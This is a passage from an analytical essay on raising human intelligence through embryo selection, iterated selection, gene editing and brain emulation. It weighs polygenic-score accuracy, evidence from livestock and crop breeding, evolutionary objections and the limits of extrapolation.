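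Herasight's researchers argue that these figures are too low, because choosing an embryo affects the child's ability and not the error in the test. Correcting for that error raises the within-family figure in UK Biobank from 0.355 to 0.456, but it doesn't make UK Biobank's short reasoning test measure everything a full IQ test does.

All the researchers work for Herasight and own shares in it. They kept the method for calculating the score secret because the company sells it, so outsiders can't check its accuracy. The researchers say a score built from public data showed the same general pattern. The Herasight score also works less well for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe. Its effect was 34% smaller in African Americans and about 41% smaller in East Asian Americans, though the East Asian sample had only 136 children.

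An independent study of British fraternal twins found much weaker prediction within families. It applied a score based on a 2018 genome-wide study to about 1,000 pairs who had taken intelligence tests. The score's correlation with *g* across families rose from 0.20 in childhood to 0.30 at about age 25. Within pairs, it rose only from 0.12 (0.02) to 0.15 (0.04).

Some of the difference must come from the scores themselves, since Herasight had more data and newer methods. But the studies also differ in how much of a score's accuracy remains within families. It was only about half for the British twins' score and 88% for Herasight's. A separate study cited by Lee and Morris found about 80%. Part of the explanation may be selective volunteering for UK Biobank, which can hide some of a score's dependence on family background, whereas the British twins were representative of families in their generation.

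Better data would improve polygenic scores, though perhaps not by much. Common variants account for about 23% of the variation in a single result on the UK Biobank test, so a perfect score built from them would correlate with that result at √0.23, or 0.48. Herasight's score, with a correlation of 0.406, already captures about 70% of the variation that common variants could explain.

Hsu used compressed sensing, a method for finding the few inputs that matter among many candidates, to estimate that geneticists would need about 100 people per causal variant. For 10,000 variants, that is a million people with both DNA data and test scores. The largest study so far has 490,700 people, and more than a third of them have imputed test scores.

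### Choosing the best of ten embryos

The expected benefit of choosing an embryo depends on three numbers, which multiply together:

gain = *i* × √½ × *r*

Here *i* is how far the highest of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. For ten draws it is 1.54 SDs. The factor √½, or 0.71, is there because only half of the genetic variance in a population lies between the children of the same parents. Accuracy within families is *r*. With Herasight's uncorrected figure, the gain is:

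1.54 × 0.71 × 0.355 ≈ 0.39 SDs, or about 6 IQ points

The comparison is with an embryo picked at random from the same ten. The next table shows how the gain changes with accuracy.

| Score used to choose | Accuracy within families | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Older score, tested in British twins at about 25 | 0.15 | 2.4 points |
| Herasight, as measured | 0.355 | 5.8 points |
| Herasight, allowing for test error | 0.456 | 7.4 points |
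| Perfect knowledge of common variants | 0.62 | 10 points |
| Perfect knowledge of all genes, heritability 50% | 0.71 | 11.5 points |

The last row corresponds to Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 estimate. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, they simulated 10 million couples and assumed that the IQs of one couple's children would have an SD of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos was then 11.5 points above the average embryo. The calculation assumed a score that could rank embryos perfectly. Twelve years after that estimate, the best available score gives about half to two thirds of that gain.

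Advocates and critics of embryo selection largely agree on the size of the gain. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of genetic enhancement, puts it at about 6 points for ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical blog post, simulated 100,000 families and also got 6 points. The critic adds that one person's scores on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average. Parents would therefore find the gain hard to notice in one child, but random test error would average out across many children and the gain would remain.

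The chosen child could easily turn out less intelligent than a sibling would have been. In data collected by Hsu, the IQs of siblings raised together correlate at 0.47. With that correlation and a gain of 0.39 SDs, the embryo with the best score would grow up to have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling only about two times in three.

The limits of fertility treatment reduce the average gain further. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, notes that patients typically have about five embryos, and that the best one may not survive freezing or implant. With the best score available in 2016, choosing the best of ten embryos would in theory have added about 3 points. After allowing for losses, the estimated gains in two groups of real patients were 0.39 and 0.68 points. A score twice as accurate would double those figures, to roughly one point.

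Each additional embryo adds less to the gain. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates a gain of 10.5 points from 100 embryos and 11.5 points from 200. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one SD. The formula gives a similar number, between 10,000 and 20,000 embryos for a gain of 15 IQ points (one SD) at Herasight's uncorrected accuracy.

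Companies' advertised figures can sound larger because they don't measure the gain over an average embryo. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a startup whose model projects a difference of 14.3 points between the best and worst of ten embryos. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the best should be only about 7 points above the average. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, reports an outside estimate of closer to 5 points. The service costs about $6,000 on top of fertility treatment, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine says that clinics should not yet offer such testing.

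### Repeating the selection

Selection among a single couple's embryos can only use alleles that the two parents carry, and each embryo gets a random half of each parent's DNA. Iterated embryo selection would relax both limits by using stem cells from the best embryos to make the eggs and sperm for another round. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes a passage in which Shulman and Bostrom expected those eggs and sperm to mature in six months or less.

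Each round brings together favourable alleles from different embryos, so later embryos could have combinations that no couple could have produced. Shulman described the idea in 2009, but it goes back to a 1998 paper by the geneticists Haley and Visscher, according to a comment collected in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*.

If every round added 6 points, ten rounds would add 60 points, or 4 SDs. With perfect prediction and 11.5 points per round, they would add 115 points, or 7.7 SDs, slightly more than Benson-Tilsen's target. At six months per round, ten rounds would take about five years, plus the two decades the child would need to grow up.

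These totals are optimistic, because the gain per round would probably shrink. As selection makes the favourable alleles more common, the embryos differ less, so the best one exceeds the average by less. The score would also lose accuracy. Many of its variants are only markers for nearby causal variants, and each new generation of eggs and sperm reshuffles the DNA and separates some markers from the variants they mark. To update the score, geneticists would need test results from people with similar genomes, who would not exist yet.

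Inbreeding is another difficulty, because repeatedly crossing closely related embryos would bring together harmful recessive alleles. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expected that the method would either need many donors at the start or have to use some of the selection to remove those alleles. With many donors, the child would be less closely related to any would-be parents.

The main obstacle is making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which nobody has yet done. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that the first embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million, and says the method could stay out of reach for decades.

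### Editing the variants directly

Editing could in theory produce much larger gains than choosing among a few embryos, because it doesn't depend on which alleles the parents have. Visscher and colleagues modelled the effects of editing up to ten variants for each of several traits, assuming that the variants found by genome-wide studies were themselves causal.

The results depended heavily on allele frequency. Editing five sites lowered LDL cholesterol by about five SDs, because a few alleles strongly protect against high cholesterol and nearly everyone lacks them. For traits other than blood fats, such as blood pressure, ten edits produced a change of about one SD.

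Ten edits would probably have a smaller effect on intelligence, since researchers have found no rare allele that greatly raises it. If ten common variants each add 0.3 IQ points per copy, and the average person has one of the two possible copies of each, editing all ten sites would add 3 points.

Hundreds of edits could produce a much larger gain. Van den Berg and colleagues found 620 lead variants for intelligence. If each again explains 0.01% of the variation in scores, or 6.2% together, and its two alleles are equally common, the formula gives a maximum gain of √1,240, or about 35, genetic SDs. Multiplying by √0.062 converts this to 8.8 trait SDs, or about 130 IQ points. Variants that together explain little of the variation between people could therefore, on paper, raise someone's intelligence far beyond the human range.

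That calculation assumes that each lead variant causes its association, but most are probably only markers for a causal variant nearby. This hardly matters for selection, because an embryo that inherits a favourable marker also inherits the surrounding DNA, usually including the causal variant. Editing changes only the targeted DNA letters, so changing a marker would leave the causal variant as it was and the child would gain nothing. *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules* makes the same point about livestock. Breeders can select animals by a linked marker, but editing requires the causal variant itself, and studying one thoroughly takes years with current methods.

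If each of the 620 clusters contains 20 equally plausible candidates and the editor picks one at random from each, about 31 edits will change a causal variant. The expected gain falls from 130 points to about 6.5, roughly what a couple could gain by choosing the best of ten embryos. The other 589 or so edits would not affect intelligence but might affect other traits.

Finding the causal variant in a cluster is called fine-mapping. Larger samples help because they reveal small differences in the strength of association between neighbouring variants. Samples of people with varied ancestry also help, because two variants that nearly always occur together in one population may occur separately in another. If two variants always occur together, researchers can't tell them apart statistically and have to edit each one in living cells and measure what changes. In January 2025 Visscher and colleagues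 wrote that very few causal variants for common diseases were known with certainty, but they expected this to change within a generation.

An editor could avoid the problem by changing every candidate in a cluster to the version that goes with higher scores. With 20 candidates per cluster, this would take 12,400 edits, so it might be simpler to build the DNA from scratch. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that existing scores would be good enough to design a synthetic genome, but estimates that one would cost about $1 billion and probably will not be feasible for decades.

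Present editing tools can't make anywhere near that many changes in an embryo. According to Visscher and colleagues, by early 2025 engineered versions of CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, could make dozens of separate edits but could not target hundreds or thousands of variants at once. The group thought that editing tens or hundreds of causal variants might become possible in about 30 years. Editing is also risky because the tools sometimes change DNA in the wrong place. In the group's model, the health and fertility of people with edited genomes fell substantially if at least 20% of edits caused such errors and the errors were moderately harmful.

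They also calculated how much mistakes in the list of variants would reduce the benefit. For a trait such as blood pressure or IQ, the loss is roughly proportional to the error. If two of ten equally important variants are not causal, the change is 20% smaller, and if researchers have overestimated every effect by 10%, it is about 10% smaller.

The maximum additive gain could underestimate the largest possible gain because it covers only alleles that people already carry, while an editor could make changes that don't occur naturally. Visscher and colleagues give the example of sickle cell disease, a blood disorder that doctors can treat by raising the level of fetal haemoglobin. A common variant near the gene for one regulatory protein changes that level slightly. Doctors have raised the level far more by editing patients' blood cells to target the same protein. A similar edit for intelligence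 might achieve more than hundreds of edits with small effects, but researchers designing it would need to understand how the gene affects the brain, and they can't learn that from a list of associations.

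## Checking whether the sum holds beyond the observed range

Researchers measure the effects of genetic variants in people who nearly all score within three or four SDs of the average. A forecast of 30 SDs depends on those effects still adding up in a genome unlike any that has existed. The best evidence that they would comes from breeders, who have shifted some plant and animal traits by tens of SDs. But other traits stopped improving much sooner, and nobody knows which of these groups intelligence resembles.

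### Why effects look additive in living people

Most genetic variation in living populations looks additive. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) reviewed evidence from several species in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* and found that additive effects typically account for over half of the genetic variance, and often nearly all of it. Across 86 human traits, the average correlation was 0.58 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins, the two-to-one ratio that additive effects predict.

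Hsu argues that a simple sum can predict traits well even though biology is full of interactions between genes. If two alleles each have a frequency of 1%, about 2% of people carry each one, but only about one person in 2,500 carries both. Nearly everyone in a study who carries one therefore lacks the other, so any interaction between them hardly affects the results. The same reasoning is a problem for Hsu's forecast, because an engineered genome could contain many combinations that almost no living person has.

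Hill and colleagues analysed a two-locus model that shows a good fit can be very misleading. In the version below, I reverse the signs so that the rare alleles help.

Alleles B and C each have a frequency of 10%. A copy of either adds 5 IQ points in someone who lacks the other, but together they push the same process too far.

| Copies of B and C | Share of people | True effect in IQ points | Effect predicted by adding |
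|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 0 | 0.2 |
| One | 29.2% | 5 | 4.2 |
| Two of the same allele | 1.6% | 10 | 8.2 |
| One of each | 3.2% | 5 | 8.2 |
| Three | 0.4% | 5 | 12.2 |
| All four | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 16.2 |

The best-fitting straight line explains 88% of the genetic variance, with each copy adding about 4 points. An engineer who trusted this line would install all four copies and expect a gain of 16 points, but the result would be no better than having no copies.

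Interactions this strong are easier to detect when the alleles are common. In this model, additive effects would explain 69% of the variance if both alleles had a frequency of 20%, 43% if both were at 30%, and none if both were at 50%. The twin correlations are therefore evidence against many strong interactions of this kind between common alleles, but they provide little evidence about rare alleles or weak interactions.

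It also matters whether the favourable alleles are common or rare. If the rarer allele is usually harmful, as Hsu and proponents of the mutation-load theory suppose, most people already carry most of the favourable alleles, and nearly every pair of them occurs together in millions of people. Replacing rare harmful alleles therefore moves a genome towards combinations that are already common, whereas adding rare favourable alleles moves it away from them.

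Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component*, raise the more basic objection that a large additive share of variance can't establish that the underlying effects simply add. The standard analysis first lets additive effects explain as much variance as they can, and assigns only the remainder to interactions. Huang and Mackay built alternatives that gave priority to dominance or to interactions between pairs of variants. In simulations, each analysis almost always captured more than 40% of the genetic variance, even when its assumptions about how the genes acted were wrong. In real data on human height, both alternatives explained more variance than the additive analysis. A large additive share is still useful for predicting differences between people.

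### How a slight bend changes a large extrapolation

Interactions between genes don't necessarily invalidate the forecast. Hansen (2013), in *Why Epistasis Is Important for Selection and Adaptation*, explains that their direction matters more than their number. As favourable alleles accumulate, gains speed up if the alleles tend to strengthen one another and slow down if they tend to weaken one another. With no overall tendency, the two kinds of interaction cancel out and the trait responds much as if every effect were additive. Very strong interactions can also turn a helpful allele into a harmful one.

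Even a slight bend in the relationship matters a great deal far from the average. Suppose adding up the effects of a person's alleles predicts an ability of *x* SDs above average, but the true value is *x* − *x*²/40. The table compares this downward bend with an equally slight upward one.

| Predicted by adding (SDs) | With a slight downward bend | With a slight upward bend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
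| 3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 15.6 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 52.5 |

In both cases, the straight line accounts for 99.9% of the genetic variance among ordinary people. With the downward bend, ability peaks at 10 SDs, and further "favourable" alleles lower it. Benson-Tilsen's target of seven SDs loses about one SD, whereas a forecast gain of 30 SDs shrinks by three quarters.

Nobody knows whether the effects of variants that raise intelligence grow, shrink or stay the same as a genome carries more of them. Le Rouzic (2014), in *Estimating directional epistasis*, writes that geneticists rarely measure such trends, partly because they lack simple methods. IQ scores make the trend harder to measure because test publishers often adjust them to fit a bell curve, which can hide a trend or create one.

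Searches for individual interactions in people have found few. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction* tested whether the effects of known variants depend on the rest of the genome. Across 53 traits in 291,273 people, it found evidence of this for only 16 pairings of a trait with a variant. *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale* searched 1,952 genes and 55 traits in 395,517 people and found 11 cases in which two damaged copies of a gene had an effect that did not fit the additive model. These results suggest that large interactions are uncommon, but a slight departure from additivity spread over thousands of variants would be almost undetectable at any one of them.

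The evidence is less reassuring in yeast, where researchers can control the environment and measure nearly all the genetic variation. In *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, additive effects explained 43% of the variation in traits on average, and interactions between pairs of variants explained 9%. A 2026 study, *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, found larger non-additive effects. Genes explained 95 to 99% of the variation in ten traits, but their additive effects explained only 38 to 76%.

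The common-variant pattern can also fail within the range of living people. In *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*, Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 74 traits and found widespread departures from the pattern at one or both extremes. Rare variants with large effects could cause such departures without any interaction, so the finding is a reason for caution about extrapolating from common variants but doesn't prove that effects fail to add.

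### What breeders have achieved

In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois began breeding one line of maize for high oil content and another for low. Each year they analysed individual ears and planted seed from roughly the best fifth. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports that after 61 generations the lines differed by 34 of the original population's standard deviations (SDs), and that selection had taken their oil content beyond anything found in unselected maize. Hsu quotes a similar figure, 32 SDs, from the geneticist James Crow.

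The high line's oil content kept rising, from about 4.7% in the original kernels to 22.4% after about 100 generations. Dudley's figures imply an original SD of about 0.4 percentage points, so the high line alone had moved by more than 40 SDs. The low line stopped responding to selection when its kernels had almost no oil left.

This is strong evidence that selection can take a polygenic trait far outside its original range, and it disproves any general claim that a gain of 30 SDs is biologically impossible. But the 40 SD change was a little less than a fivefold increase in oil. The original plants differed so little that even a moderate change in oil covered many SDs.

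The experiment also doesn't show that the original alleles simply added up. Dudley thinks many initially rare alleles could explain much of the progress, and estimates that at least 69 genetic factors affected oil. But that estimate is calculated from the progress itself, so it isn't an independent check. Earlier estimates, made when the line had improved less, were lower.

Two other explanations may also be partly right. Hill argues in *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* that such small breeding populations lose much of their initial variation by chance. On his account, continued gains must come increasingly from new mutations, which the maximum additive gain doesn't include. Dudley points to signs of interaction between genes. Crosses between the high and low lines had less oil than the average of their parents, while some crosses between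 related high lines had more. If interactions mattered, the effects of some alleles changed as the rest of the genome changed.

Chickens are Hsu's other example. He writes that wild hens lay about one egg a month and farm hens almost one a day. Hill describes a more controlled comparison, in which researchers kept modern hens alongside descendants of older flocks that breeders had stopped selecting. On an average day, 57 of every 100 hens from the 1950 line laid an egg, compared with 73 from a 1993 commercial line. Meat chickens changed more. At six weeks, a 2001 strain on a modern diet weighed 2.9 kg, compared with 0.6 kg for a 1957 strain on its own diet. Genetic change accounted for about 80% of the improvement.

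Some of these gains harmed the animals' health. American dairy cows doubled their milk yield in almost 50 years, with about half of the increase due to genetic change, while their fertility fell by around 1% a year. In one experiment, researchers selected fruit flies for more bristles for 80 generations. When they stopped, the number of bristles dropped sharply, because some of the alleles that added bristles also reduced the flies' fitness. Breeders can sometimes repair the damage if they measure it. After they began selecting meat chickens for healthy legs, 75% of birds in the modern lines had good leg health, compared with 68% in unselected lines from 1972.

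Other traits have stopped improving. Winning times in the Kentucky Derby have barely changed since about 1950, although owners breed from the fastest horses and estimates of the heritability of racing performance approach 50%. A 1988 genetic analysis predicted substantial improvement, which did not appear in the winning times. Greyhounds follow a similar pattern. Hill considers several explanations, including a physiological limit and a lack of useful mutations, and says he does not know the answer.

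Selection on mouse behaviour has reached limits too. When researchers selected mice for running on a wheel or building nests, progress stopped after about 20 to 25 generations, possibly because natural selection was working against it. By contrast, *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* describes similar mice, selected by other researchers, whose shin bones lengthened steadily with no sign of a limit.

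Intelligence seems more like running speed than like the oil content of maize. A kernel can store more oil in place of starch and still grow, but running speed depends on muscles, heart, lungs and bones working well together, and thinking probably depends on many parts of the brain in a similar way. This comparison is only suggestive, but it means the maize result should not be the default expectation for a mind.

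### Many tested steps or one large jump

The Illinois breeders measured the oil in each ear and didn't need to know what any allele did. A plant with a bad combination of alleles produced poor kernels or none. Growing each generation therefore tested the new combinations before the breeders built on them.

Selection also kept working when genetic effects changed. Dudley cites work on chickens in which a stretch of DNA that seemed to have only a minor effect had a major effect in one genetic background and none in another. *Using deep learning models as a genetic architecture for the simulation* reports that, in simulated breeding, the trait with the most complex interactions responded slowly at first. By generation 40 it had improved more than a moderately complex trait, because selection had turned variation from interactions into additive variation.

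Someone who edits thousands of sites at once has neither advantage, because the effect estimates come from people near the average and nobody tests the combinations along the way. Iterated embryo selection has the same weakness, since no embryo grows up and is tested before the next round begins. Ten rounds are therefore more like a single large change than like ten generations of maize breeding.

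A cautious programme could raise ability by one or two SDs, wait for the children to grow up, test them and update the list. That would make the forecast much more reliable, but each step would take about two decades. Repeating the first 100 generations of the Illinois maize selection experiment in humans would take 2,500 years, at 25 years per generation.

### Why evolution has not done it already

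If greater intelligence were useful and had little downside, natural selection should already have spread the alleles responsible. Benson-Tilsen calls this objection "Algernon's law", and the writer Gwern Branwen discusses it as the Algernon argument. Algernon is the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story whose enhanced intelligence does not last. The argument implies that any simple change with a large benefit probably has a hidden drawback.

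Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned the objection into a heuristic. Before trusting a proposed enhancement, they ask why people have not already evolved it, and they accept three kinds of answer. The trade-offs may have changed, as with the brain's need for food. People may value abilities, such as proving theorems, that natural selection does not favour because they do not lead to having more children. Or evolution may have been unable to make the change, as with mutation load.

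The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell expects the remaining variants to be mostly slightly harmful mutations, alleles whose benefits come with drawbacks, and alleles that help only in certain genetic backgrounds. Enhancement should work when it repairs harmful mutations, but alleles with drawbacks would bring those drawbacks along, and alleles that depend on their background might do nothing, or do harm, in a heavily edited genome. Mitchell also stresses that chance affects how a brain develops, so even a perfect genome would not guarantee a particular result.

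The biologist P. Z. Myers makes a harsher version of this objection to Hsu in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*, on Freethought Blogs. He argues that evolution has been adjusting humans for a long time and that the biological basis of intelligence has not improved much in 100,000 years. He compares Hsu to a novice who designs a car by choosing every part for speed alone and ends up with one nobody would want to drive. Myers also objects that 10,000 genes is half the human genome, but this overstates the problem because Hsu was estimating variants, and many variants can affect the same gene. Still, genes that affect the brain often do have other functions.

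Scott Alexander replied on his blog Slate Star Codex that the car argument makes sense in theory but does not fit the evidence. More intelligent people tend to live longer, to be taller and fitter, and to have less heart disease and diabetes, which is the opposite of what a trade-off between intelligence and health would produce. One study he cites attributes 95% of the link between intelligence and lifespan to genetics. He suggests that favourable alleles may remain uncommon because of mutation load, because some help people who carry one copy but harm those who carry two, or because their drawbacks mattered mainly when food was scarce and infections were common.

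These correlations are good evidence against a large general trade-off within the normal range. They are weaker evidence about particular alleles, since a few could have serious harmful effects even if most have none. Some of the correlations may also arise because tall people and clever people tend to marry each other, rather than because the same alleles affect both traits.

Alexander is less confident about extreme changes. He imagines ten genes that protect the heart, each with a version that raises intelligence instead. Switching one might do little harm because nine would remain, but switching all ten could be disastrous. He is therefore fairly comfortable with designing a child with an IQ of 150, which occurs naturally, but unsure about 300. As with intelligence itself, the combined effect of many changes may differ from the sum of their separate effects, but here the harm is to the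 heart.

Selection on alleles of small effect is also too slow to support Myers's argument from time. If people one SD higher in intelligence had 5% more children, an allele that adds 0.3 IQ points (0.02 SD) per copy would increase the number of children by only 0.1% per copy. It would take about 4,400 generations, or more than 100,000 years, to rise from a frequency of 10% to 90%. Useful alleles of small effect could therefore still be uncommon even if they had no drawbacks.

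Ancient DNA suggests that selection continued into recent millennia. Work from David Reich's laboratory indicates that alleles associated with intelligence became more common in Europe over the past 9,000 years, raising average polygenic scores by about one SD, with most of the increase more than 2,000 years ago. The size of the change is uncertain because scores calibrated in living people may work poorly for ancient populations. If the direction is right, though, improvements were still available, and evolution was making them about a hundred times more slowly than the maize breeders did.

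The heritability of intelligence fits this picture. Selection tends to use up additive variation in traits that strongly affect reproduction. *The Origin of Additive Genetic Variance Driven by Positive Selection* gives the example of wild female red deer, whose lifespan and number of offspring have zero heritability, while their leg length is much more heritable. Intelligence is substantially heritable, so selection on it was probably not very strong. The simulations in *The evolution of genetic architectures underlying quantitative traits* (Rajon and Plotkin, 2012) also fit, because traits under moderate selection came to depend on the most genes. Neither piece of evidence is decisive, and Hill and colleagues caution that a trait can have low heritability and still have plenty of genetic variance if the environment affects it even more.

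The evolutionary objection is therefore a reason to expect unforeseen harm, which becomes more likely the further a genome is from any that has been exposed to selection, but it doesn't prove that nobody could be much cleverer than people are now.

### What "30 SDs above average" could mean

In a norming group of 2,000 people, about three should score more than three SDs above the average, and probably nobody will score above four. Test publishers have to extrapolate beyond that. Tests also have ceilings, because someone who answers every question correctly cannot score any higher. Hsu describes how the psychologist Anne Roe gave 64 eminent scientists an unusually difficult test. Their median scores were around four SDs above average, which is near the limit of what comparison with other people can establish.

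A score 30 SDs above average, or an IQ of 550, therefore means nothing as a rank, but it can describe a genome whose favourable alleles, weighted by their estimated effects, add up to a total 30 SDs above average. To predict ability from that, a forecaster would need a scale with a true zero, such as the number of problems solved per hour, and would need to know how much people differ on it. If one SD were 10% of the average, as it roughly was for oil in maize, a gain of 30 SDs would mean four times the average performance, and if it were 30%, ten times. We could not infer from either figure whether the mind could solve a problem that no human could solve in any amount of time.

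Extrapolating the sum can go wrong even for a trait with a clear scale, such as height. Hsu's data gave about the same number of variants for height as for intelligence, so his method predicts a similar maximum gain. One SD of height among men is about 7 cm, so a man 30 SDs above average would be about 3.9 metres tall. With ordinary proportions, he would weigh more than ten times as much as an average man, but his bones would have only about five times the cross-section. Adding up the allele effects predicts his height but doesn't account for whether his bones could support him.

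## Applying genetic findings to an emulated brain

Even if every favourable allele kept its full effect, an emulation would have no alleles to change. The person's genome helped to build the brain that the scan copies, but the emulation can run without it, so editing the genome after the scan would not change the emulation.

The size of this problem depends on when the variants act. If a variant changes how strongly adult neurons signal to each other, an engineer could adjust the strength of those signals in a detailed emulation. If it changes how many neurons a fetus makes, the engineer would have to add neurons to a brain that has spent decades learning without them.

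### When the variants act

Most of the evidence suggests that genes influence intelligence through early development. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* (Goriounova and Mansvelder, 2019), a review of genome-wide studies, concludes that most of the genes associated with intelligence play a part in development, probably before birth. Many of them help precursor cells divide and become neurons, help new neurons move into the right layer of the cortex, or help nerve fibres find their targets.

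Studies of developing brain tissue support this. *Comparison of chromatin accessibility landscapes during early development of prefrontal cortex* examined which stretches of DNA are open, meaning the cell can read them, as the front of the human brain forms. Variants associated with cognitive performance were concentrated in the open stretches, though less so as development went on. *Whole-Genome and RNA Sequencing Reveal Variation and Transcriptomic Coordination* found that genes linked to education were over-represented among genes whose activity falls as the brain develops. *Identification of brain cell types underlying genetic association with word reading* linked cognitive ability to young neurons in fetal cortex and to the cells that divide to make them.

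But some of the genes function in adults. Goriounova and Mansvelder list several that help neurons release chemical signals and others that help supply cells with energy. *A combined analysis of genetically correlated traits identifies 187 loci* points to myelination, the insulation of nerve fibres, and to the production of new neurons. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* links genes for cognitive abilities to all 13 types of brain tissue in a database of samples from adult donors, most strongly to the frontal cortex.

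The rare-variant results include some good candidates for adult repair. Among the 26 genes that van den Berg and colleagues identified, *KCNMA1*, *CACNA1A* and *CACNA1E* encode ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave a neuron. People with a damaging variant in *KCNMA1* scored 0.52 SDs lower, about 8 IQ points. If a volunteer had such a fault, an engineer could try restoring the channel in every simulated neuron. The repair might help less than expected, because the same fault could have altered how the brain grew.

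Nobody has worked out what share of the genetic effect on intelligence arises before birth. These studies show when a gene is active, which isn't necessarily when a variant near it affects intelligence. A gene that is most active in the fetus could still affect test scores through what it does at age 40.

Malawsky and colleagues found that a polygenic score predicts IQ better in older children, even though the same genetic influences seem to matter at ages 4, 8 and 16. One reason, Goriounova and Mansvelder suggest, is that able children find their way into surroundings and schooling that strengthen their abilities. If so, some of the difference in intelligence between adults would come from years of extra practice. A scan copies whatever the volunteer learned, but changing a simulated neuron would not supply the practice she missed.

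### What brain scans say about ability

An engineer could ignore genes and look for what distinguishes the brains of intelligent people. So far, this approach has found only weak correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* describes brain volume as one of the best-replicated correlates of *g*, but the correlation was only 0.24 in an analysis of 88 studies that Goriounova and Mansvelder cite, down from 0.33 in an earlier analysis of 37. In a single sample of 13,608 adults, it was 0.19, according to *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs*. Volume therefore accounts for about 4 to 6% of the variation in intelligence. The genetic correlation between cognitive ability and a general measure of brain size and shape is also low, at 0.21, according to *General dimensions of human brain morphometry inferred from genome‐wide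 association data*.

Connectivity predicts intelligence no better. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* tested whether intelligence correlates with three measures of how efficiently activity in the whole brain is organised. The researchers calculated 30 correlations from several samples, some of which overlapped. Three were statistically significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance, and those three averaged only 0.10.

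Noise may explain part of this. Researchers estimate functional connectivity from how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together, and the estimate changes from one scanning session to the next. In *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome*, Raghav, Guerrero and colleagues (2026) used repeated scans of 179 pairs of twins to separate this noise from real differences. They found that genes influenced many connections, but a substantial fraction of connections did not fit the assumptions of the twin method.

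Sometimes even the direction of an effect is unclear. In one experiment that Goriounova and Mansvelder describe, people who did better on a reasoning test had brains that used less energy. In another, people with higher fluid intelligence showed more activity in frontal and parietal areas during a hard memory task. The amount of grey matter correlates positively with intelligence at about age 10 and negatively at 12, when the cortex has begun to thin. An engineer could not tell from these findings whether to increase or decrease activity, or whether to add or prune connections.

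The important differences may still be detectable. Each point in an ordinary brain scan averages over many thousands of neurons, and the scan for an emulation would have to be far more detailed. With such scans of many people, researchers might find much stronger predictors of ability. For now, as Deary and colleagues put it, "mechanistic accounts are lacking".

### Scanning exceptional people

The easiest way to get a very intelligent emulation is to copy a very intelligent person. If ability follows a bell curve even at the extremes, one person in a million is about 4.8 SDs above average, with an IQ of about 171. A world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 of them. If only one in 100 agreed to a scan, that would leave 80 volunteers, and each scan could be copied any number of times.

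The method needs a working emulation and a way to find the right people. Finding them is hard because IQ tests distinguish poorly between people more than four SDs above the mean. Some people also get extreme scores partly by luck. If a test correlates at 0.9 with true ability, people with one-in-a-million scores would average 4.3 SDs in true ability, about 7 IQ points below their scores. Recruiters could also consider candidates' achievements, much as Hanson expects employers to do when they choose whom to copy.

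Scanning a clever volunteer requires no knowledge of genetics, because the scan copies her ability whether it came from her genes, her schooling or chance events in the womb. The limit is the ability of the most intelligent living person, who would be a little over six standard deviations above average if intelligence follows a bell curve.

### Scanning genetically enhanced people

A team could exceed that limit by scanning adults whose genomes were selected or edited before birth. It could measure their intelligence before scanning them, instead of relying on a sum of estimated genetic effects.

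With present methods, though, this would be a step backwards. Choosing the best of ten embryos adds about 6 IQ points, so an average couple's child would have an expected IQ of 106. If heritability is 50%, the children of two people who are each 4.8 SDs above average would average about 2.4 SDs above, or an IQ of 136. Embryo selection would raise that to 142, which is still 29 points below the parents, so a project with access to such parents should scan them instead.

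The genetic route becomes worthwhile only when the technology can raise an ordinary child's IQ by roughly five standard deviations, or make the children of exceptional people more intelligent than their parents. If every round of iterated embryo selection added 6 IQ points, it would take about 12 rounds to bring an ordinary couple's child to an IQ of 171, and the children would then need time to grow up.

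### Growing a brain in software

Instead of waiting for a child to develop, a team might simulate brain development from an edited genome. The software would model how cells divide, neurons move and connections grow until it contained a brain. This would avoid the developmental mismatch, because each variant could act at its usual time.

Simulating a brain's growth from its genome would give up the main attraction of emulation, which is that builders can copy a brain without understanding how it developed. Goriounova and Mansvelder report that only 1.4% of the variants associated with intelligence change a protein. Most lie in DNA that probably controls when and where genes are active, so the simulation would have to predict the effect of each change in many kinds of cell at many stages of growth. The simulated brain would also need a simulated body, with hormones and senses, and people or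 software to raise the child. At ten times normal speed, growing up would take about two years.

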